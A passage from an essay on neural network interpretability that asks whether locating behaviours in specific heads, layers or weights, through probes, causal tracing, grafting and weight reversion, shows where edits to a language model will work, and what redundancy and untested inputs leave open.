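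Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the probe-chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the model, and in many cases edits to the random heads did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own. None of the five had stood out in the probe's results. Editing any one of these heads can evidently control truthfulness, but the model may not normally use that head to do so. Applying current to the rabbit's auditory cortex raised the same problem.

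More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in two models that fill in missing words in any order. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in layers where the traces had become weak. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a tracing error probably doesn't explain the difference. Even the high correlation in LLaDA is weaker support for using tracing to choose where to edit than it seems, because it compares the average pattern over layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing one fact helps to edit that fact.

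Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that locating a skill in a model's weights, rather than in its activity, can guide changes to the model. They used their scores for individual components to combine models with different skills, giving each model more influence over the components that seemed to matter most for its skill. Across the combinations they tried, this worked better on average than the alternatives.

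The choice of new weights explains much of the disagreement. ROME and the edits of Wang and Veitch search for whatever values produce the desired answer, so they can give a component control over the answer that it didn't have before. Grafting uses only values that fine-tuning produced, so the experimenter chooses the place but not the values. The same is true of the reverse test, which returns one component of the fine-tuned model to its earlier weights. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the change to that component.

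### What copying leaves open

Researchers who can copy a network exactly must still decide what counts as a component. Loos and Eberle divide a behaviour by position in the text, Sun and colleagues by head and neuron, and Kwon and colleagues by patterns of input across a whole table of weights. All three could be right about the same network and still give different answers about where it stores a behaviour.

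Redundancy also remains a problem. In Nief's experiments, either of two routes could sometimes supply a fact, so reverting only one might have changed nothing. Copies make it easy to test combinations of components, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

An experimenter also cannot test every input. Loos and Eberle used between 43 and 150 prompts for each behaviour, a reasonable number for such a study, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. The unedited copy can serve as a control for any of these sequences, but only if someone thinks to test that sequence. An edited network may match the original on every tested input and differ on others, as the layer with weights [2, −2] does on (0, 1).
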